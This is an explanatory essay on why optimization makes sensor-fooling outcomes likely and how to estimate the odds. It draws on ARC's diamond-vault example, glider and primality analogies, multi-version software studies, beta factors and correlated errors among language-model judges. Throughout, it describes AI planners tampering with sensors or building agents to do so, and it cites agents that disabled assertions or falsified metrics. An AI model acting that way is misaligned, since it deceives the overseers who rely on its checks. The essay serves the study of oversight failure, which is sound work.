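# How Optimization Makes Rare Sensor-Fooling Outcomes Likely, and How to Estimate the Odds

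## Sensors that agree for the wrong reason

People often judge an outcome by an instrument because they cannot look at the outcome itself. A programmer relies on a test suite, a company that trains chatbots relies on a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people will rate highly), and a guard relies on cameras. A *sensor* here is anything whose reading someone uses to judge an outcome. Occasionally, every sensor on a job is wrong at once, and they all show success although the outcome they were meant to detect did not happen. This may be very rare among ordinary inputs, but it may not stay rare when a search goes through thousands of possible plans and picks one for its predicted readings, because a plan that fools the sensors passes the same test as a plan that works.

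The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set it out for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Their "SmartVault" is a building full of sensors and actuators, which can stop even a sophisticated robbery if someone works them in the right way. The owner does not know the right way, and so builds an AI system to do it:

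1. A predictor takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence.
2. People look at the predicted footage and say whether it looks good.
3. A second model learns to predict those judgments.
4. A search runs through action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage should get a good judgment.

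The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. Its flaw is that no step refers to the diamond itself. Locking the right door at the right moment leads to footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. Nothing in the search favours locking the door over the other two.

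Installing more cameras, some of them watching the others, helps because agreement among many cameras is good evidence that the diamond is there. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) explains that such agreement almost never happens by chance, because a picture of a diamond is a particular pattern of millions of pixels, the views from different angles have to fit one another, and the object has to stay the same from one frame to the next. But if a robber notes how the diamond looks and swaps it for a good copy between two frames of video, the cameras will still agree, because somebody built the copy to look right. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't rely on them. The defence may fail against sufficiently complex plans, and they think it dangerous for an owner to have to keep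 adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### Gliders and coincidences

The vault example has no numbers, but Paul Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center, provides some for Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to calculate with. Each cell in its grid is alive or dead. At every timestep, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, if undisturbed, reappears after four steps one square to the right and one square down.

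Some scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, each of which fires when a particular cell is alive. B sits 25 cells from A along a diagonal. The scientists do not know the rules and cannot see the grid. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. Gliders link the two sensors. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel from A to B.

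Someone who does know the rules can check this. Suppose the grid starts with a random 10% of its cells alive. Five given cells all start alive with probability $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and a glider cycles through four shapes as it travels, so the chance of one starting in a given place is about 0.004%. This simple estimate assumes that nothing gets in the glider's way most of the time. It is crude because it leaves out gliders that form later and understates the debris in the grid. The result is less than half of the observed 0.01%, but it is still forty times the figure for coincidence, which is enough to show that most of the pairs come from gliders.

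When the pair fires, the cause is usually a glider. But about 1% of pairs are coincidences, since a coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance and the total chance of a pair is one in ten thousand. In these cases, one glider passes A, an unrelated glider passes B, and the timing happens to fit. Christiano does not count such a pair as a glider. He also does not count the case where a glider passes A and crashes, and a new one happens to form nearby and head for B.

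Stranger things could also trip both sensors. He puts the chance that an "acorn", a small pattern that grows for a long time, does so at 0.000001%, though he is not sure an acorn can and uses it for illustration. If the sensors are physical objects inside the grid, there can also be a machine whose purpose is to convince the scientists that a glider went by. In a random grid, such machines account for a vanishingly small part of the link between A and B, so they would be easy to forget.

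The *base distribution* is the distribution of inputs or plans before any selection based on their readings. In the grid it is the random starting patterns, and in the vault it is the action sequences the search would propose if it never used the footage. In an *honest success*, all the sensors report success because the outcome occurred, as when a single glider travels from A to B. In a *false agreement*, all of them report success, by accident or by design, although the outcome did not occur, as with the two unrelated gliders. When actions cause a false agreement by changing the readings but not the outcome, it is *measurement tampering*, a term used in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). A *pass filter* is a search that accepts any plan for which every sensor reports success.

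### Coincidence, accident and aim

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also proposed a toy experiment in which an agent can insert gliders at the edge of the grid. The grid is 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). There are now two ways to make the sensors fire 200 steps apart. The agent can clear the debris between them and send one glider down the diagonal, or it can send a separate glider to each sensor with the right delay. The second method produces the same event that happened by accident in the random grid. With an agent present, that event could still be an accident, but it could also be the result of a blind search or something a planner built on purpose. Different things set the probability in each case, so one estimate won't work for all three.

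The first case is accidental coincidence, in which two sensors err at the same moment for reasons unrelated to each other or to anyone's plan. For example, a pressure plate that weighs the vault's diamond might jam on the night the camera freezes. Multiplying the sensors' failure rates, then correcting for any faults they share, gives an estimate of the probability. Adding sensors makes such a coincidence much less likely, as long as their faults are unrelated. A third sensor with an error rate of 0.1% reduces the probability from one in a million to one in a billion.

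Tampering that a search finds by chance is different, because a single action can cause every wrong reading. The planner in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* generates actions randomly or exhaustively, checks them with the predictor, and stops at one that looks good. It has no model of the cameras and no preference for deceit. A tampering plan passes only if it makes every sensor wrong in the same direction. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher observes that partial tampering tends to be visible, as when one camera shows the diamond in place and another shows an empty pedestal. Successful tampering should therefore be very rare among random plans, and Christiano thinks it is much easier to harden sensors against random actions than against a powerful system that is trying to fool them.

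Two things keep the probability of tampering from falling to zero. First, any planner that proposes coherent, competent actions is more likely both to do the job and to tamper, because fewer of its plans are noise. Second, there is always one simple plan that tampers, which is to build another agent and leave the tampering to it. However hard the sensors are to tamper with, the probability of tampering is at least the chance that the planner finds that plan.

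A search can also produce many false passes without aiming for them, and Christiano's best example comes from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random $a$ smaller than $n$, computes the remainder when $a^n$ is divided by $n$, and passes $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Primes always pass. Almost all composites fail after a try or two, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, so the test works well on random numbers in that range. Only about one in 1,800 of the numbers that pass for every $a$ is a false pass.

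If we also require the number to have a property that is rare enough among primes and common enough among the composites that pass, a number that meets both conditions is probably composite. In an extreme case, we could search for a number above 7 that passes for every $a$ and is divisible by 7. No prime above 7 is divisible by 7, so the search will find only Carmichael numbers, starting with 1729 (7 × 13 × 19). The test is as good as it was before, and only the search criteria have changed. Christiano worries that requiring plans to be feasible and look good might have the same effect as requiring divisibility by 7.

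For stumbled-on tampering, one can first estimate how often tampering occurs in the base distribution, using direct sampling if it is common enough and rare-event methods if it is not. One can then calculate how selection changes that frequency.

That frequency is nearly useless when a planner picks actions *because* of what they do to the readings, as the robber with the copied diamond does. Adding sensors does not multiply down the odds of being fooled as it does for coincidences, since the planner can take the extra sensors into account. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, and another that fills the room with tiny machines able to fake the result of almost any experiment. The odds of such tampering depend on whether a plan for it exists, whether the planner can find it, and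 whether it is easier than guarding the diamond. They depend very little on how often a random sequence of actions would build such machines.

Cryptographers also have to distinguish random inputs from adversarial ones. *Prime and Prejudice*, by Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, analyses primality tests when a possibly malicious party supplies the number, such as a server that sends parameters to the users of a secure messaging protocol. A test's error rate on random numbers does not predict its error rate on numbers an adversary chooses. Likewise, the better evidence about aimed tampering in AI comes from attacks that search directly for a sensor's errors, and from counts of how often trained models fool the checks on their work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists earlier work in which agents disabled a program's assertions (lines that halt it when something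 is wrong), leaked labels, or falsified intermediate metrics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who has returned to ARC as its director, expects that developers will likely train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks, or to appear to.

Accidental and deliberate tampering are not always clearly distinct. Training is itself a search, and it can find by chance a network that then tampers deliberately. The external-agent plan is similar, since it arises by accident but everything it does afterwards is deliberate. The Alignment Research Center also takes seriously a possibility it finds extremely weird, that a capable planner might produce tampering plans even though nothing inside it distinguishes them from honest ones, much as no step of the Fermat test comes out differently for a Carmichael number than for a prime. Whether this can happen with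 cameras and diamonds is an open question. If it can, the planner's intent will be a poor guide to which estimate to use.

### From ordinary plans to the chosen one

Most of the writing on the vault describes what could go wrong without estimating how often it would. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples, Christiano explicitly claims only that the failures are possible, and adds that it would be interesting to find the most probable ones and estimate their probability. ARC has since moved some way in that direction. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a programme that uses a model's internals to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically, without waiting for an example. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag a plan whose good readings arise for an unusual reason, is "mostly on the back burner".

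Suppose, using numbers that Christiano and colleagues made up for another purpose, that the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. They note that 1% would be unrealistically large for random actions. With these numbers, the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. A pass filter that draws its plans from this distribution will select a tampering plan about half the time, although only 1% of the plans in the distribution involve tampering.

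Now suppose that the plans share some innocent-looking property, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which corrupts the memory next to it. If the chance of tampering among these plans is 49%, the diamond looks safe about half the time, almost always because of tampering. The sensors and the filter are the same as before, but the plans come from a different supply. So we can't be reassured by a low rate of false agreement without also knowing the rate of honest success and having some idea of where the plans come from. If false agreement has probability $p$ among ordinary plans, what is its probability in the plan that the search chooses?

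## Estimating how often sensors fail together before any search

To answer that, we first need to estimate $p$. A false agreement happens when a plan fails and every sensor misses the failure. Only 1% of plans in the made-up vault stop the robber, so nearly every plan fails, and $p$ depends almost entirely on how often all the sensors miss the failure. Here, a sensor *fails* when it reports success although the outcome did not occur. We can ignore false alarms because a pass filter throws out any plan that sets one off.

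Multiplying the sensors' individual failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together, because a single cause can make them all fail. Suppose the vault has a camera, a pressure plate and a motion detector, and each fails on 1% of the plans that lose the diamond. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on $0.01^3$ of those plans, or one in a million. But suppose one losing plan in a thousand freezes the computer that collects the readings, so that all three sensors keep showing an undisturbed room. Each sensor still fails on 1% of losing plans, but a tenth of those failures now come from the frozen computer. The joint failure rate is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the rate for independent failures. Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the difference, because their individual rates are the same in both cases.

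The frozen computer is a *common cause*, a single condition or action that makes several sensors fail together. Because of it, extra sensors add almost no protection. With only two of the three sensors, the joint rate would be about 0.108%. Adding the third lowers it only to 0.100%, while under the product rule it would fall a hundredfold.

### Hard inputs

Sensors can fail together even if they share no wiring. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this happens in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams to the same specification, and take a majority vote on the output. Their argument works just as well for cameras or test suites.

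Of all the programs that teams might write for the specification, let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction that fail on input $x$, so $\theta$ is high for hard inputs. Suppose we pick two of these programs independently.

1. On a given input $x$, each program fails with probability $\theta(x)$. Since we picked them independently, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.
2. On a random input, the chance that both fail is the average of this, $E[\theta^2]$.
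3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E\,\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\theta.$$

The first term is the product rule. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ is the same on practically every input. So even if two teams work in complete isolation, their programs will fail together more often than the product rule predicts. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

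*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs, where $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. One input has $\theta = 0$ and comes up 99% of the time. The other four have $\theta$ between 0.1 and 0.7. A random program fails 0.58% of the time, so the product rule predicts that two programs will fail together 0.0034% of the time. The true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. If one program has failed on an input, the chance that the second has failed on it too is 64%.

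With $n$ sensors, the joint rate is $E[\theta^n]$. As $n$ grows, this falls towards the share of inputs on which $\theta$ is exactly 1, and adding more sensors of the same kind cannot take it below that share. People often report a correlation $\rho$ between two sensors' failures instead of a variance. If both sensors fail at rate $p$, the joint rate exceeds the product $p^2$ by $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Even a weak correlation matters when failures are rare. If two sensors each fail on 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently.

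A designer can do better by making the sensors different on purpose. Littlewood and Miller worked this out in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If the teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the same averaging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E\,\theta_A \cdot E\,\theta_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

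Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a camera fails only on plans that fill the room with smoke, and a pressure plate fails only on plans that leave a fake of the right weight. If no plan does both, the two sensors never fail together, so they do better than independent sensors would. Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, since $2\theta_A\theta_B$ is never more than $\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2$. The designer's difficulty is finding methods whose hard inputs differ.

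### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

The best-known experiment on this is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

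Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A pass filter is only fooled when every sensor fails, so the closer comparison is with groups of programs that all fail. We can calculate how often this happened from the failure counts that Knight and Leveson published. An average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, 36 times as many as if the programs had failed independently. An average trio all failed on about 1.1 inputs, roughly 7,000 times as many as under independence. Adding the third program cut joint failures by a factor of 12, but it would have cut them by a factor of more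 than 2,000 if failures were independent.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one of the two.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They objected to the casual development process and the classroom programmers, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later study of their own in which identical faults were rare, with one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight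 & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was wrong, since programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, as many of theirs did. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence.

Another objection was that two programs that give *different* wrong answers should not count as a joint failure, because they will not outvote a correct one. This has some merit for programs with 241 output values, though Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. The objection doesn't apply to sensors that report only success or failure, because any two that miss a lost diamond give the same wrong answer.

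The strongest evidence supporting Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The study used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics was on the team. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the one problem they had tested, not that redundancy is useless. In their experiment, a single program failed 0.07% of the time on average, and three programs with a majority vote failed 0.004% of the time. If failures had been independent, the rate with voting would have been about 0.0001%.

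AI coding agents make the same kind of shared mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models, each writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. The other 21 had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from different companies. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it could not help when two of the three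 had the same bug.

### The beta factor

These experiments needed dozens of programs and a reference answer for every input. The owner of a vault has three sensors and perhaps a few years of maintenance records, far too little to estimate $\theta(x)$. Safety engineers have long had the same problem. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common causes can undo the benefit of redundancy, and that the nuclear industry has had guidelines for modelling them since 1975.

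The most widely used method is the *beta factor*. It divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and a fraction $\beta$ that come from a cause which takes out the whole group. If each of $n$ components fails with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

For the three sensors and the frozen computer, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\beta p$ is 0.1%. The second term is less than one in a million.

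ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives an example of two computer disks in a place that sometimes overheats. Out of 100 recorded disk failures, 8 came from overheating that destroyed both disks, so $\beta$ is 0.08. Each disk fails at a rate of 0.017 per year. If we treat that as a yearly probability and ignore repairs, the product rule gives a 0.03% chance of losing both disks in a year. The beta factor gives 0.16%, most of it from overheating. If there are no failure records, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a procedure for estimating $\beta$ from features of the design, such as how well it separates the components.

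The method is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always makes every component fail, whereas 551 of the 1,255 coincident failures in the 1986 experiment involved exactly two programs. The alpha factor method uses a separate fraction for each number of components that fail together, but it needs more data. When failures are very rare, there may be no joint failures on record. Setting $\beta$ to zero in that case would mean assuming independence, which Butler and Finelli argue against in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They say that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

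The term $\beta p$ is enough for a rough estimate. With a guess of even 1% for $\beta$, the estimated joint rate can't fall below $0.01p$, however small the product of the sensors' individual failure rates is. An owner who wants a lower rate has to look for sensors that share fewer causes of failure.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models as sensors. They ask several models whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better, and trust the verdict if the models agree. Language models are one of the few kinds of sensor whose joint failures researchers have measured on a large scale.

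*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models' errors also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

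A judge that works from its own knowledge will pass a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers from 39 models. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its score, even after controlling for the model's actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The base distribution therefore matters here as well, because a model that resembles the judges will tend to make errors the judges miss.

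A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A single judge was wrong on about a third of the questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence.

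Kohli tested whether ambiguous questions caused the shared errors. Grouping the questions by how much the 100 people disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because their $\theta$ measures how hard a question is for the judges, which may differ from how hard it is for people.

Kohli summarises the panel by an effective number of independent votes, $k/(1+(k-1)\bar\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average error correlation. The nine judges have an effective number of 2.18, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise it above about 2.6. This number does not directly give the joint failure rate, because two independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on about 10% of questions, twice as often as all nine were.

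The newest models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, against 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. These correlations and error rates imply that two of the frontier models would both be wrong on about 5% of answer pairs, compared with about 16% for two of the open-weight models, so the frontier models were still the better sensors.

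Hossain and colleagues also found something close to what Littlewood and Miller recommend. Using a different company's frontier model made almost no difference to the correlation. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to a panel of six frontier ones doubled its effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models are wrong more often, and a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three frontier models alone. That may not be a problem in a pass filter, where every judge has to approve and an extra judge can only make false agreement rarer, but the small models will also reject many good answers.

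A single correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated the errors in one vulnerable group of judges, the measured correlation sometimes fell while the majority's decisions got worse. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture how programs fail together, so they used a function of the input instead.

### The worst region

All of these rates are averages over ordinary inputs, so they hold only while the inputs stay ordinary. In the example with five inputs, two programs fail together 0.37% of the time because 99% of inputs are easy. On the hardest input, where $\theta$ is 0.7, they fail together 49% of the time. If that input became common, the joint failure rate would rise towards 49%, even though neither program had changed.

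A search makes such inputs common. A losing plan gets past $n$ sensors with probability $\theta(x)^n$, so if a search keeps only plans that pass every sensor, the losing plans it keeps come mostly from where $\theta$ is highest. Only one losing plan in a thousand freezes the vault's computer, but more than 99.9% of the losing plans that get past all three sensors freeze it. A search that can predict the readings may go straight to such a region, as researchers have done by optimizing objects to fool a camera and a lidar together. It is then more useful for the owner to know that all three sensors fail every time on a certain kind of plan than to know the average rate of 0.1%.

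## How choosing plans by their readings changes the odds

A pass filter throws away nearly every plan it sees. What it keeps is a mixture of honest successes and false agreements, and the proportions of that mixture are easy to work out. Let $f$ be the probability that a plan from the base distribution gives a false agreement, and $g$ the probability that it gives an honest success. No other plan passes, so

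$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{f}{f+g}.$$

Suppose one ordinary plan in a billion tampers with all the vault's sensors ($f = 10^{-9}$) and one in a million protects the diamond ($g = 10^{-6}$). Then about 0.1% of the passing plans are false, which the owner may accept.

Now suppose the owner wants the vault to withstand a much better robber. Far fewer action sequences will stop him, so $g$ falls, say to $10^{-11}$. A picture of an undisturbed diamond looks the same whoever the robber is, so it is no harder to fake, and $f$ stays at $10^{-9}$. The sensors are as good as they were, and tampering is still a one-in-a-billion event among ordinary plans, but the share of false plans is now 99% because honest success has become rarer than tampering.

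So a small $f$ means little until we compare it with $g$. This is a problem for the owner, because people mostly use a search for tasks they can't do themselves, which tend to have a small $g$. In line with this, *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of how far AI can go in discovering new knowledge, recommends putting more effort into verifying each candidate as new valid discoveries become scarcer.

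### Searching for longer

An owner who is worried about the 99% might let the search run longer, hoping that something better turns up. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a search that draws $N$ independent candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. In the notation used here, the probability that it submits a false plan is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}\,\Big(1-(1-f-g)^N\Big).$$

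The second factor is the chance that any plan passes, and it is the only factor that depends on $N$. In the hard version of the vault, a search through a million plans finds a passing plan about 0.1% of the time, and a search through ten billion almost always finds one. In both cases, 99% of the passing plans found are tampering plans. The longer search is more dangerous because it nearly always gives the owner a plan to execute, which raises the chance of executing a tampering plan from 0.1% to 99%.

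Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same argument about computer programs. If a model keeps writing programs until one passes the unit tests, more attempts can't reduce the chance that the passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling at any budget. They had models write programs for two benchmarks with limited tests, then ran the passing programs through much larger hidden test suites. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. The formula predicts this if weaker models have a lower $g$ and an $f$ that is not much lower. Some of the models could not have matched the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

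Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, which seems to contradict the formula. It rose because they were averaging over many tasks. Suppose two tasks have the same $f$ of 1%, but the easy one has $g$ = 50% and the hard one has $g$ = 0.5%. Within each task, the share of false passes is the same on every attempt. On the first attempt, most passes come from the easy task, and only 4% of all passes are false. By the tenth attempt, the model has almost certainly finished the easy task, so nearly all the new passes come from the hard one, and 63% of the new passes are false.

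The length of a search is therefore a clue about $g$. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-check mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had passed. Among problems on which the model needed two attempts to get a mix of passes and failures, 28% of the passing answers were false, compared with 35% when it needed three to four attempts and 49% when it needed five to eight. A language model doing the same check found only about half as many false answers as the experts.

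### Adding sensors and requirements

Everything an owner adds to a pass filter, whether a new sensor or a new demand on the plan, works in the same way. It keeps some fraction of the false plans and some fraction of the honest ones, so

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{f}{g} \times \frac{\text{fraction of false plans kept}}{\text{fraction of honest plans kept}}.$$

Suppose the owner of the hard vault, where the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a false plan, installs a sensor that catches 99% of the false plans and accepts all the honest ones. The odds drop to 1 to 1, so about half of the passing plans are false. A second sensor that catches 99% of the remaining false plans and accepts all the honest ones would reduce that share to about 1%. With only the first sensor, if it also rejected half of the honest plans, 67% of the passing plans would be false instead of 50%.

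The 99% catch rate has to hold for false plans that already get past the other sensors. The rate measured on ordinary failures can be far higher than the rate on those plans, for the reasons Eckhardt and Lee gave.

If a single cause can defeat every sensor, adding sensors can lower the false share only so far. Suppose one false plan in a thousand freezes the vault's computer, which defeats any sensor the owner could connect to it. The first new sensor still misses 1% of the false plans, but a tenth of those it misses are freezing plans. After a second sensor, the false share is 9.8%, instead of the 1% it would be if the sensors failed independently. After a hundred more, it is still 9.1%. If the task then becomes a hundred times harder again, the share rises to 91%, and more sensors connected to the same computer can't lower it.

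The Alignment Research Center warns that a plan could build an outside agent to do the tampering, which also sets a minimum for the false share. If ordinary plans build such an agent with probability $\varepsilon$, the false share is at least $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+g)$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, this minimum approaches 100% as the task gets harder and $g$ shrinks toward zero. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell how much this matters in practice, and building a capable agent may be conspicuous enough for the owner to catch by looking at the plan's actions.

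Data on language models used as judges show something like the floor. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. If most judges accept a wrong answer, adding more judges to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to accept it. Extra votes also help correct answers, so the net effect depends on the same ratio as before. In a long search, more votes raise the false share when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

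### How far selection can raise a rare event

A rule that draws $n$ candidates from the base distribution and keeps one can multiply the probability of any event by at most $n$. For example, it can keep a tampering plan only if at least one of the $n$ draws is a tampering plan, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance for a single draw. This limit applies to best-of-$n$, which keeps the candidate with the highest score, even if tampering maximizes that score. Best-of-16 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most 16 in a billion. Raising it to one half would take at least 500 million draws.

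For a pass filter, the limit is $1/(f+g)$, which is also the average number of plans it must draw to get one that passes. In the hard vault, the limit is about 990 million, enough to raise a probability of one in a billion to 99%.

Neither limit covers training, or a planner that constructs its plans, because these can shift probability directly without drawing and discarding anything. There, researchers usually measure the shift by the KL divergence,

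$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

where $P$ is the base distribution and $Q$ the selected one. For each plan, $Q(x)/P(x)$ is the factor by which selection changed its probability, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among selected plans.

Suppose an event has probability $p$ under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$. If we sort the plans into two bins, those in the event and those outside it, and forget everything else about them, the divergence can only fall. What remains gives a lower bound:

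$$D(Q\,\|\,P) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $q = 1/2$, the right-hand side is 9.7 nats, or 14 bits. No method can bring the event to even odds with a smaller shift. Rao and colleagues apply nearly the same bound to training a model on answers it finds only once in $N$ attempts. To make such an answer appear with probability $q$, training must move the model by about $q \ln N$ nats, minus a correction of at most 0.7 nats.

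The bound does not imply that a shift of two or three nats is safe. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-$n$ has a divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. A model that behaves exactly like the base distribution 90% of the time and tampers the other 10% has a smaller divergence, 1.75 nats, but tampers about six million times as often as best-of-16 could. The divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a few plans have become enormously more likely, whereas drawing $n$ candidates makes each plan at most $n$ times as likely. We can therefore infer much more about a model's rare behaviour from knowing that it was best-of-16 than from knowing only how many nats it has moved.

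### The least unlikely way

These limits apply to false agreement from any cause, but some causes are usually much more likely than others. If an event can happen in several separate ways with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then once it has happened, the chance that it happened in way $i$ is $p_i$ divided by their sum. Very small probabilities tend to differ by orders of magnitude, so the largest one usually makes up almost all of the sum, and a rare event that does happen has usually happened in the most likely of these ways. The theory of large deviations, a branch of probability, makes this precise.

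Coin tossing shows the effect. Tossing 100 fair coins gives 70 or more heads about once in 25,000 tries. When it does, there are exactly 70 heads 59% of the time and no more than 72 heads 94% of the time. About one in 70,000 of these cases has 80 or more heads, because totals closer to 70 also meet the condition and are much more likely.

A "way" here means a group of outcomes. Any particular sequence with 70 heads is exactly as likely as a hundred heads in a row, but getting 70 heads is more likely overall because many more sequences produce that total. Similarly, elaborate tampering plans could together be more likely than a simple one, if there were enough of them to make up for how improbable each one is.

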